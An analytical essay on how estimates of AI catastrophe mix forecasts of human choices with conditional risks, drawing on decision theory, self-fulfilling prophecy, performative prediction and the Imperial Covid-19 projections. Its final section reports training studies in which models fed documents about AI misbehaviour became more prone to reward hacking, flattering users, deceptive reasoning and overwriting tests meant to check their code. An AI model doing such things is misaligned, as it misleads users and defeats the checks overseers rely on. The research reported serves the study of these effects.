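Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, also distinguishes unknowns that depend on somebody's decision, such as future emissions, from facts such as climate sensitivity. Applying this distinction to AI means listing the factors the risk depends on and asking who, if anyone, can control each one.

### Acts and states

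The statistician Leonard Savage published the usual framework in 1954. It separates acts, which the decision-maker can choose, from states of nature, which affect the outcome but which the decision-maker can't choose. An act and a state together produce a consequence. In Savage's example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that might be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it first, or throw it away. To decide, the cook needs to know how likely the egg is to be rotten and how much it matters to lose five eggs or wash a saucer, but doesn't need to know the probability of choosing the saucer.

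Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, sets this out formally. States get probabilities, and consequences get utilities, which are numbers for how much the decision-maker values them. The value of an act is the average utility of what it leads to, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

$$U(\text{act}) = \sum_s P(s) \times V(\text{consequence of the act in state } s)$$

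The formula has no term for the probability of the act.

The same layout works for AI. In an example with invented numbers, an expert gives a 40% chance that aligning advanced AI, meaning getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, is hard and a 60% chance that it is easy. The world can develop AI fast, or in a guarded way with slower steps and more testing. The expert estimates the risk of catastrophe in each of the four cases and averages across each row.

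| Pathway | Risk if alignment is hard (40%) | Risk if alignment is easy (60%) | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 50% | 5% | 20% + 3% = 23% |
| Guarded development | 20% | 1% | 8% + 0.6% = 8.6% |

Both totals are scenario-conditional likelihoods, so neither depends on which pathway the world is likely to take. Guarded development lowers the risk by 14.4 percentage points, and anyone able to choose the pathway can weigh that reduction against the delay.

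The comparison also holds across a wide range of views about how hard alignment is. If *h* is the probability that alignment is hard, the gap between the two pathways is 4 + 26*h* percentage points, which ranges from 4 points if alignment is certainly easy to 30 if it is certainly hard. With these figures, an optimist and a pessimist would agree that guarded development is safer but disagree about how much to sacrifice for it.

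Savage's model assumes that acts don't affect the probabilities of the states. Spohn considers this a severe restriction, and Savage himself asked whether it was "good, or even possible" to insist on it. The assumption could easily fail in the AI example. Guarded development might give researchers time to find designs that are easier to align, and so lower the chance that alignment is hard from 40% to 30%. The total for guarded development would then be 6.7% instead of 8.6%.

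Spohn prefers a model by Peter Fishburn, which has no separate states and uses the probability of each consequence given each act. The IPCC's statements about passing 2°C have this form, with emissions scenarios in place of acts. So a full set of scenario-conditional likelihoods contains all the probabilities needed to choose between the pathways, provided that each figure describes the effects of choosing a pathway, and not merely what one could infer from learning that the world had taken it.

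### Levers and outside uncertainties

Policy analysts have their own version of this division. Robert Lempert, one of the critics of consensus probabilities for emissions, set it out with Steven Popper and Steven Bankes in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a 2003 study for the research organisation RAND. They sort the material of a decision into four groups, which they label XLRM:

- Exogenous uncertainties (X) are factors outside the decision-makers' control that may affect whether a strategy succeeds.
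- Policy levers (L) are the near-term actions that the decision-makers are considering.
- Relationships (R) describe how the uncertainties and levers produce outcomes, usually as equations in a computer model.
- Measures (M) are the standards by which people rank the outcomes.

The first two groups correspond roughly to Savage's states and acts, although Lempert, Popper and Bankes don't require a probability for every uncertainty, because they look for strategies that do well across many futures. XLRM also adds relationships. In Savage's model an act and a state fix the consequence, whereas an analyst using XLRM can admit that nobody knows how actions and uncertainties combine to produce outcomes. This is of some importance for AI, because two people might agree about how hard alignment is and how much testing companies will do, and still disagree about whether that kind of testing catches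 the dangerous failures.

The team tried the method on how to combine economic growth with a healthy environment over the 21st century. The main policy lever was a pollution tax that speeds up clean innovation. The uncertainties included growth rates, the resilience of ecosystems and population size. They also included "future decisionmakers", with their information, values and capabilities. A government that sets a tax this year can't control what its successors will do about it in 2050, even though the policy's success depends on them.

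Lempert (2016) describes another example, an analysis of water supply in the Colorado River basin over the next 50 years. The analysis tested hundreds of options for managing the river in 24,000 possible futures and scored the results on 26 measures. The futures varied the climate, the demand for water and the behaviour of future decision-makers. Analysts in this tradition thus treat some human choices as levers and others as uncertainties, depending on who makes them and when.

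So nobody can sort the variables into choices and outside conditions without first naming a decision-maker. The sustainability study named no particular one, but presented its analysis as if a gathering such as a United Nations environmental summit were using it. A worldwide pollution tax is a choice for such a summit but an outside condition for a power company.

### Can people put probabilities on their own choices?

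Savage's model leaves out probabilities for acts. Spohn and the philosopher Isaac Levi went further and argued that a person deciding between options shouldn't assign probabilities to them. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong form of this thesis. In the weak form, people who are still deliberating must regard each option as a serious possibility. In the strong form, they should give the options no probabilities.

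Spohn's simplest argument is that such probabilities don't help anyone decide. A person choosing between two acts compares what each would lead to and picks the better one, however likely they were to pick it. Spohn grants that people say things like "it's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter", but takes this as a forecast that the weather probably won't be warm enough and that nobody is likely to offer 1,000 marks for doing it. The remark is out of place once the person has to decide whether to put on the shorts.

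Levi's argument relies on bets, which philosophers often use to measure strength of belief. Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she chooses red. She should be willing to pay up to $100 for the bet, because she can order the red and collect. But paying $100 for a chance of $100 normally indicates certainty. If bets measure belief, the diner must be certain that she will choose red, so white was never open to her. The same reasoning would apply to every decision, so only the best options would ever be open, and principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by denying that the diner has probabilities for her options while she deliberates.

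The thesis covers more than the acts themselves. If an outcome depends on what a person does, then an overall probability for the outcome reveals a probability for the act. Spohn shows this by rearranging the usual rule for combining conditional probabilities:

$$P(\text{act}) = \frac{P(\text{outcome}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) - P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act})}$$

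Suppose the expert in the example above also states an overall risk of AI catastrophe of 15%. The expert must then put the probability of fast development at (15 − 8.6) ÷ (23 − 8.6), or about 44%. An overall P(doom) therefore includes a political forecast, which anyone who knows the two conditional figures can work out. If Levi and Spohn are right, a ruler with the power to choose between fast and guarded development shouldn't have an overall P(doom) while deciding.

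Several philosophers have objected, mostly to the use of bets. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz pointed out that being willing to do two things together doesn't imply being willing to do one of them alone. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but shouldn't accelerate if there is any doubt that he'll swerve. Similarly, the diner may be happy to bet on red and order red, yet refuse a $100 bet on its own if she has any doubt about what she'll order. Levi replied that in his set-up she chooses the bet and the wine together, which leaves no room for doubt, and that if she considers the bet on its own she has stopped deliberating about the wine.

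Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) gives a more general reason to distrust such bets. They can interfere with what they are supposed to measure. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident with a million dollars riding on it, because the bet might keep him awake. His drop in confidence doesn't show that he had no probability before the bet. He adds that people have plenty of evidence about their own choices, such as what they chose last time, and that it would be odd if an onlooker could use this evidence and they could not.

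Joyce (2002), in *Levi on Causal Decision Theory and the Possibility of Predicting One's Own Actions*, also holds that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief, and argues that people need beliefs about their own acts to be agents at all. But Joyce agrees that these beliefs play no part in justifying the choice, and this agreement matters more for likelihood statements than the rest of the dispute. Hájek points out that some theories of choice do use probabilities for acts. One of them, Richard Jeffrey's, defines the probability of a consequence given an act as a ratio with the probability of the act in the denominator. Rabinowicz answers that a person could have the conditional probability without the ratio. This seems right, because the expert above arrived at 23% and 8.6% without considering how likely either pathway was.

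The remaining disagreement may be partly about words. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, compare a person who is deliberating to an old-fashioned airport arrivals board while its flaps are spinning. Someone may remember the arrival time it last showed, but should wait for the new one. Similarly, a person who begins to reconsider a decision may remember having thought they were 70% likely to go ahead. It makes little practical difference whether we call that figure a probability or a record of a probability that is now suspended.

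So the objections are strong against the claim that people can't or mustn't have probabilities for their own options, but much weaker against Spohn's claim that people don't need them.

### Does the argument carry over to humanity?

The thesis applies only to a person's own options while they are deliberating about them. Levi accepts that people can assign probabilities in the ordinary way to other people's choices and to their own future choices. The scientists who write an IPCC report don't choose the world's emissions, and a forecaster who estimates the risk from AI doesn't choose how the world develops it. Both can therefore assign probabilities to pathways without contradicting the thesis.

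The pathway results from the decisions of many companies, governments and investors, each of which has to guess what the others will do. Forecasters and readers are part of humanity, but that does not make the pathway their choice, because humanity does not deliberate in the required sense. No single body compares fast with guarded development and then carries out the one it prefers. Fast development could even come about without anybody choosing it, if every company would rather go slowly but none is willing to do so alone.

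Groups with a proper decision procedure are a harder case. Hájek notes that people attribute beliefs and deliberation to groups, and he finds the thesis especially implausible there, partly because groups have no inner experience of deliberating. A more practical reason to doubt it is that some members can predict what others will choose. While a company's board debates whether to release a model, its finance department can estimate an 80% chance of release and plan accordingly, and the board is still just as free to decide.

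The point about usefulness does carry over. A coalition of states strong enough to set the pathway could use the 23% and the 8.6% directly, and would gain nothing from a forecast of its own decision. Those who can't set the pathway also need to estimate how likely each one is. For example, a small country with no influence over the pathway might be deciding how much to spend on preparing for disruption. If it thinks fast development is 70% likely, its overall probability of catastrophe is 0.7 × 23% + 0.3 × 8.6%, or about 19%.

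Most decision-makers fall between these cases. Suppose a company's support for a guarded approach would raise the chance that the world adopts one from 30% to 35%. Its support would lower the overall risk by 5% of 14.4 points, or about 0.7 points. That is a twentieth of what the coalition could achieve, but still a large effect for one company to have on the risk of a catastrophe. In Fishburn's terms, the company's act is to give its support, and it must assign probabilities, conditional on that act, to what everyone else does.

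One moral worry about predicting one's own choices is that people who treat their likely choices as a problem to be dealt with fail to acknowledge that they are directly responsible for them. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) accepts that this worry has some merit, but argues that it doesn't rule out self-prediction altogether. A gambler who expects to lose control in a casino can use that prediction well by leaving the bank card at home. If the gambler instead concludes that there is no point in trying to stop, the prediction has become an excuse.

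The same sentence about AI can be a forecast or a statement of intent, depending on who says it. "The world will race ahead whatever we do" may be a sound forecast from the government of a small country. But if the government of the country leading AI development says it, that government is partly announcing what it intends to do and presenting it as a fact about others.

### How the line moves with the decision-maker

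The table below sorts six variables common in discussions of AI risk. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone with them and enough computing power can run the system. "State" means the variable is a state of nature for that decision-maker, even if it is a choice for someone else.

| Variable | One leading AI company | Small country | Government of a leading AI country | Coalition of the main AI powers |
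|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of alignment | state | state | state | state |
| Speed of AI progress | mixed | state | mixed | mixed |
| Spending on computing | lever for its own, state for rivals' | mostly state | lever at home, state abroad | lever |
| Release of model weights | lever for its own models | state | lever at home, state abroad | lever until release |
| Safety requirements | lever for its own practice, state for the law | lever within its borders | lever at home, state abroad | lever |
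| International halt | state | state, though it can join | cannot achieve it alone | lever |

Larger decision-makers can generally treat more variables as levers they control, rather than states they must estimate. A treaty is the clearest example. The main powers decide whether to sign one, while a single company or small country can only estimate the odds and prepare for both results. There are exceptions, such as a small country whose factories make an essential part of advanced chips, which would have some control over everybody's computing.

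Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, provide a set of AI scenarios on which to try this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers extinction the likely result of the current course, and they describe four ways in which the world might respond to advanced AI. The four differ in who would have to do the choosing:

- In "Light-Touch", which resembles the present, governments intervene little and companies make most of the decisions. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default, though not as a stable one.
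- In a "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide. It can choose to start, but whether it keeps its lead depends partly on its rivals.
- In "Off Switch and Halt", which they favour, countries first build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development, and later use them.
- In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back because each expects the others to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead.

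Nobody can simply choose the last of these, because it arises from what several governments expect of one another. Barnett and Scher think it is stable only while countries can monitor rival projects and interfere with them. That is probably easy at present because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but it might become harder. Conditioning a likelihood on this scenario would therefore mean assuming that monitoring and interference remain technically feasible, even though the condition looks political.

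The Off Switch complicates the table differently, because it is a plan for creating a lever. A group of governments that wanted to halt AI development tomorrow might have no reliable way to find all the relevant computing hardware or enforce the rules. If they spent several years building the means to do both, they could then choose to halt. Whether a variable counts as a lever can therefore depend on earlier decisions, and an assessment that lists only today's levers would miss the option of creating more.

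### Variables that are partly chosen

The speed of progress is the hardest entry in the table to classify, because people talk about it both as something that is happening to them and as something that companies are doing. People choose how much money and computing power to put into AI, but the capability that a given investment produces is a fact about the technology, and a forecaster can give it a probability distribution. This is similar to the distinction between emissions and climate sensitivity.

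It also suggests that a scenario should specify people's choices rather than their results. Climate scenarios specify emissions, and models then estimate the temperature. An AI scenario defined by fast progress, such as "AI outperforms human experts by 2030", would be more like a climate scenario defined by 3°C of warming, because both mix what people did with how the world responded. "Fast development" in the worked example should therefore describe how much developers spend and what testing they do, and leave the date of any breakthrough uncertain.

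Spending also depends on progress, because investors put in more money when the systems improve. It is still a choice for someone who can cap the amount of computing regardless of the returns, but for everyone else it is partly a response to how well the technology works. A cap could also become less effective at controlling progress over time. Barnett and Scher list the trend in the computing needed for leading systems among their open research questions, and if that amount falls far enough, a limit on large data centres would no longer restrict progress much.

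The difficulty of alignment is the closest thing in the table to a pure state of nature, but it still depends partly on which kinds of system people choose to build, since some may be easier to align than others. People also choose how much alignment research to do. An analyst can define difficulty as the amount of work a given type of system would need, and treat the amount of work done and the type of system as choices. Alternatively, the analyst can let the probability of "hard" differ between pathways, as in the version of the example where guarded development lowered it to 30%. Either approach works as long as the same benefit isn't counted twice.

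Whether the availability of model weights is still a choice depends on timing. Before release, the developer can decide whether to publish them, and a government may be able to stop it. After release, copies spread and nobody can recall them, so everyone, including the developer, has to treat their availability as a given. Barnett and Scher expect that, by default, highly capable models will be openly released. Readers who have no say in these releases can reasonably treat that as a forecast, but for the few companies that build such models, it is a statement about their own plans.

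A legislature can require companies to test AI systems before release, but it can't fully control how thoroughly they do so. In a likelihood statement, the condition "strong safety requirements" could therefore mean that the law exists or that developers comply with it, and the risk would normally be lower under the second meaning.

A halt raises the same problem on a longer timescale. Barnett and Scher think that learning to build advanced AI safely might take decades of research, so a halt could have to outlast many of the governments that signed it. The choices of later governments should be treated as uncertainties, as the RAND study treated those of future decision-makers. A coalition that chooses to begin a halt can't also choose for it to last 30 years. An estimate of "the risk if the main powers sign a halt" therefore has to include the chance that the agreement collapses, perhaps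 followed by a rush to catch up. An estimate of "the risk if a halt holds for 30 years" excludes that chance and would probably be lower, but it describes a scenario that nobody has the option of choosing.

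## Can a forecast be right if people act on it?

A forecaster can put probabilities on other people's choices, but those people may read the forecast and choose differently. Social scientists use the term reflexivity for a forecast's effect on the behaviour it predicts. This is a separate problem from lack of evidence, because even a forecaster who knew exactly how people would react might find that every number they could publish would turn out wrong.

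*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates reflexivity with an invented bank in 1932. The bank is solvent, but a rumour that it isn't leads depositors to withdraw their money, and it fails within two days. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but causes behaviour that makes it true. A footnote mentions the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy" (now usually called self-defeating), which changes behaviour so that the prediction fails. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic as an example: if a service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up. Other predictions, such as when Halley's comet will return, don't affect what they predict.

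When a rumour makes a bank fail, whoever started it can point to the failure as proof. The outcome alone can't show that a prophecy fulfilled itself, so Merton looked for cases where people had given up the belief. Many white American trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers were strikebreakers. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of unions and many jobs, had little choice but to replace strikers. Strikebreaking by Black workers practically stopped in industries whose unions later admitted them, which suggests that exclusion had caused it. This test needs a similar situation to recur under a different belief, so it can't be used for human extinction, which would happen only once.

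### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Two papers disputed this in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about prices, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones. A public prediction *P* leads to an outcome *R(P)*, where the function *R* describes how people react, and it comes true if

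$$R(P) = P$$

A forecast that meets this condition is self-consistent, meaning it is still correct after people react to it. The 1954 papers showed that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the reaction is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

At least one probability forecast will be right even if people act on it, provided the true risk doesn't jump as the published forecast changes. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the true risk can't be lower than the forecast, and if the forecaster publishes 100%, it can't be higher. So the two must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%.

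Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a risk *p* leads people to take precautions, and that the true risk becomes

$$R(p) = 0.30 - 0.5p$$

Suppose a risk is 30% without precautions, but people take more precautions when the published forecast is higher, so publishing a forecast *p* lowers the risk to 0.30 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 30% would be wrong, because the precautions would cut the risk to 15%. A forecast of 15% would also be wrong, because people would take fewer precautions and the risk would be 22.5%. The self-consistent forecast, which is still correct after people respond to it, solves *p* = 0.30 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.30 ÷ 1.5, or 20%.

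To find that number in advance, the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct forecast depends on the level of belief. If people in the example took half as much notice, the true risk would be 0.30 − 0.25*p* and the self-consistent forecast would be 24%. A correct public forecast may therefore exist even if no forecaster can work it out. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may be impossible unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

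There can also be several self-consistent forecasts. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In Palacio-Vera's model, if a good share of the group are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. This holds even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe the forecast, because people correct their expectations after each error. If nearly everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can make itself true. Merton's bank has two self-consistent forecasts, since it survives if depositors expect it to and fails if they expect it to fail. The 1954 theorem doesn't help choose between them, and a trusted forecaster who picks one is partly choosing what happens.

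### When repeated forecasts settle down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. In one of its examples, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to such changes by retraining the model on the new data, but using the retrained model changes the data again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces. Retraining a stable model would return the same model, so stability is the machine-learning counterpart of self-consistency.

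They proved that retraining converges on a stable model if people's reaction is weak enough. The sensitivity ε is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Training minimises a measure of error called the loss; β is how strongly the loss's slope responds to changes in the data, and γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

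In the risk example, with squared error as the loss, the fraction is 0.5. A forecaster who starts at 30% and then keeps publishing what the risk turned out to be last time will publish 30%, 15%, 22.5%, 18.75% and 20.6%, halving the error each time. If people reacted three times as strongly, so that the true risk was 0.50 − 1.5*p*, 20% would still be self-consistent, but repeated forecasts would move away from it. Starting at 22%, they would go to 17%, 24.5%, 13.25% and then about 30%.

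Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their conditions is missing. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a different condition. Its stability result covers any learning procedure whose average shortfall, compared with the best fixed model in hindsight, shrinks to zero over time.

All of this depends on feedback. A traffic service sees the result of its forecast every day, and a lender sees the results of thousands of loans. Someone who publishes a 20% risk of AI catastrophe can't then measure the true risk and correct the next estimate. They would have to guess how companies, governments and the public will respond, and work out the self-consistent figure from that.

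Forecasters may also have reasons not to publish the self-consistent figure even if they know it. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between *p* and the result, which counts as 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. In the first example, publishing 20% gives an average penalty of 0.160. Publishing 27.5% gives 0.149, although the true risk is then only 16.25%. Exaggerating reduces the penalty because it makes the event rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that this can happen under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence. A forecaster who cared only about safety would be tempted to go further and publish 50%, which would lower the true risk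 to 5% for as long as people kept believing such forecasts.

### A public that acts at a threshold

Now suppose the public does nothing until the published risk reaches 15%, and then takes action that cuts the risk from 30% to 5%.

| Published risk | What the public does | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | nothing | 30% |
| 14% | nothing | 30% |
| 15% | acts | 5% |
| 30% | acts | 5% |

No single number is self-consistent here. The true risk is always either 30% or 5%, but publishing 30% prompts the action that lowers the risk to 5%, and publishing 5% prevents that action, so the risk stays at 30%. The 1954 result doesn't apply because the reaction jumps at 15%. A rule that orders an evacuation once the forecast risk passes a set level would have the same effect.

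*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can overcome the problem of such jumps by choosing the forecast partly at random. Here, the forecaster could publish 15% on 60% of occasions and 14.9% on the rest. The public would act on the 15% forecast but not the 14.9% one, so the average risk would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, almost exactly the average forecast. The forecasts would therefore pass any test that treats 14.9% and 15% as practically the same.

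But the forecasts would be useless. A coin toss would decide when the public acted, so the public would face an average risk of 15%, when it could have had 5% by acting every time. Perdomo proves a similar general result, that forecasts can pass a very wide range of such tests while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many occasions for the averages to be meaningful.

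A conditional statement such as "30% without action, 5% with it" works much better here. It stays true whether or not the public acts, because it doesn't include a forecast of what the public will do. Readers can also see that acting would lower the risk by 25 points, which they could not learn from any of the single figures.

### The Imperial College report on Covid-19

The Covid-19 pandemic provides a well-documented real case. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, when the world had 6,470 confirmed deaths, gave projections for Great Britain and the United States. The team at Imperial College London simulated individual people meeting at home, school, work and elsewhere, and compared the results of different policies.

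Their best-known figures are 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Both are conditional on the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die. In their simulation, 81% of the population caught the virus. The figures exclude any extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, although simulated demand for critical care peaked at more than 30 times the supply.

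The team then modelled mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it. The best version combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s away from others. It halved deaths, but demand for critical care still peaked at eight times capacity. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, an article critical of the report, quotes its mitigation figures as about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and 1.1–1.2 million in the United States. The remaining option was suppression, which meant cutting contacts enough to make the epidemic shrink and keeping them low until a vaccine arrived, perhaps in 18 months or more. Ferguson and colleagues called it "the only viable strategy at the current time".

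The British government changed course the same day. Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021) report in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* that the government abandoned mitigation and introduced almost all of the recommended measures within days. On its page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, the government confirms that the modelling informed policy and calls it the best assessment of the evidence at the time.

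The report may also have changed the kind of advice ministers received. Van Basshuysen and colleagues draw on work by the philosopher Jonathan Birch about SAGE, the group of scientists advising the government. At first, SAGE listed measures that would serve various goals and left the choice of goal to ministers. By 9 March it was endorsing a goal but leaving the means open. On 18 March, two days after first discussing the Imperial report, it recommended closing schools immediately. The timing is consistent with the report having influenced SAGE, particularly through its graph of how far demand for beds would exceed supply, but doesn't prove that it did.

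Critics later called the projections too pessimistic because far fewer people died than the projected 510,000. The Office for National Statistics had counted about 200,000 United Kingdom death certificates mentioning Covid-19 by July 2022, after more than two years that included several lockdowns and a vaccination campaign. Van Basshuysen and colleagues reply that the 510,000 was a projection for a scenario that did not occur. By this reasoning, the forecast was not self-defeating, because the report influenced which of its scenarios the country followed without making its projection for any of them false.

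The reply is correct, but it also means that the actual death toll can't confirm the 510,000 figure. Imperial researchers later estimated that restrictions had averted about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by 4 May 2020, and NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) puts the British share at 470,000. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* explains that the researchers compared actual deaths with the deaths their own model predicted without interventions. If many people would have stayed at home anyway, the restrictions averted fewer deaths than estimated. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite evidence that people in many places cut their contacts before governments told them to.

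Ferguson and colleagues had themselves written that such changes in behaviour were "highly likely" even without government orders. Their estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, even as deaths rose. It is a useful baseline, but it is easy to mistake for a forecast of what happens if the government does nothing.

Other checks don't resolve this. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon released files in *CovidSim Report 9* that let others reproduce the report's tables, and the files received a certificate of reproducibility. This answers doubts about whether the code produces the published numbers, but not doubts about the assumptions. *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* objects that SAGE never tested its models on earlier policy changes to see how well they predicted the results.

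### What stating the conditions does not fix

A conditional statement can influence which scenario people follow and still be true. It is less likely to stay true if it influences what happens within a scenario. *Report 9* assumed that 70% of households would comply with isolating people with symptoms, 50% with household quarantine and 75% with social distancing for the over-70s. Compliance depends partly on how dangerous people think the disease is, which they judge partly from published projections.

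Even people who fully comply with a rule can behave differently. Van Basshuysen and colleagues describe a German rule that allowed a household to meet one other person. Somebody could follow it by seeing a different friend every night or the same friend every time, and the virus would spread far more easily in the first case. The Imperial model represented the effectiveness of social distancing with a single parameter, and a later analysis found that it was one of the three parameters that most influenced the results. People's reaction to the model could therefore change one of its most influential parameters.

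This brings the fixed-point problem back inside the condition. Suppose a government acts, and people take less care when the published risk with action, *q*, is lower, so that the true risk with action is 0.08 − 0.6*q*. Publishing 2% would lead to a risk of 6.8%, and only a published figure of 5% would match the resulting risk. The forecaster still has to allow for this reaction, though a mistake here would put the forecast off by a few percentage points, compared with up to 25 points in the threshold example. Stating the level of compliance as part of the condition would remove the problem, but readers would then need to know how likely people are to comply that well.

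Van Basshuysen and colleagues would like modellers to build people's reactions into the models, which some epidemiologists have begun to do. This is hard because nobody understands the reactions well, and they change as people tire of restrictions or lose trust in the experts.

Another difficulty is that a successful warning can make the forecast look wrong. In the autumn of 2020 SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think scepticism about the Imperial projections may have been one reason. They offer little evidence for this link, but people do treat scenarios that did not happen as failed predictions, as Trump did with RCP8.5. Forecasters who stated the condition have a good answer to that charge, but people may still forget the condition, particularly when newspapers have printed the largest number without it.

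Van Basshuysen and colleagues compare a modeller to a doctor who warns a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years unless he stops smoking. If the patient stops and lives, nobody thinks the doctor was incompetent. They conclude that people should judge models by their effects as well as their accuracy, but only after the fact. Modellers should not adjust a result to get a better response, since "there should be no wishful modelling". That rules out publishing 50% in the earlier example to bring the risk down to 5%.

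### Warnings about AI

Warnings about AI have probably led to some precautions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs in an open letter to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading lab did. In May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British government set up an institute to test advanced models and, in November, held the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration acknowledging AI's potential for catastrophic harm. The order of events suggests the warnings helped, but the success of ChatGPT would probably have drawn governments' attention to AI anyway.

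Warnings can also speed up the development they warn against, because a technology powerful enough to end humanity is also worth having first. Early in 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email later released in a lawsuit, that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others launched OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI extinction, had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI and had done more than anyone to accelerate the field. Altman was partly teasing an opponent, and somebody might have founded a similar company anyway. The 2015 email is better evidence than the 2023 remark because it gives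 his reasoning at the time.

That reasoning resembles another of Merton's examples, in which two nations believe war between them is "inevitable". Each arms in response to the other's preparations, until the expectation of war helps to cause it. AI developers who expect their rivals to race have a reason to race too, which makes them trackers in Palacio-Vera's sense. Either "everyone will race" or "everyone will hold back" could then be a self-consistent forecast.

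An overall probability of AI catastrophe includes a forecast of this kind. A pair of conditional figures, such as the earlier 23% for fast and 8.6% for guarded development, does not include a prediction that a race is coming, but it draws just as much attention to the technology's power. It could also discourage a company that wants to hold back, if the company concludes that its restraint would change little while others race.

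Merton thought that reflexivity was peculiar to human affairs. Language models are a partial exception, because developers train them on text that includes predictions about how AI will behave. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether such text changes a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by a trick instead of doing the task properly. They trained one model on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude models often do this, and another on documents claiming that they never do, without including demonstrations in either set. The first model became more likely to flatter users and reason deceptively, and it occasionally tried to overwrite the tests meant to check its code. Standard further training removed the most serious of these behaviours,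 though smaller effects may have remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text about AI. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without eliminating them. In 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect that was accidental. Transcripts from its research on deceptive AI had entered the training data, and early versions of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated details from the fictional scenarios in them.

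These experiments show that the effect is real but give little evidence of its size in practice. The researchers added large numbers of documents written for the purpose, and the models in the second study were small by current standards. One more published estimate of AI risk would be a tiny part of any training set. Developers can also filter out such text or add more text of the opposite kind, so the effect of warnings on models depends partly on developers' choices.

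Even so, the effect complicates the earlier classification of alignment difficulty as the closest thing to a pure state of nature. If enough writing about misbehaving AI makes systems somewhat more likely to misbehave, publishing an estimate of the risk under guarded development could slightly change that risk, even if every company and government followed that pathway exactly.

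## What do published estimates of AI catastrophe assume about human choices?

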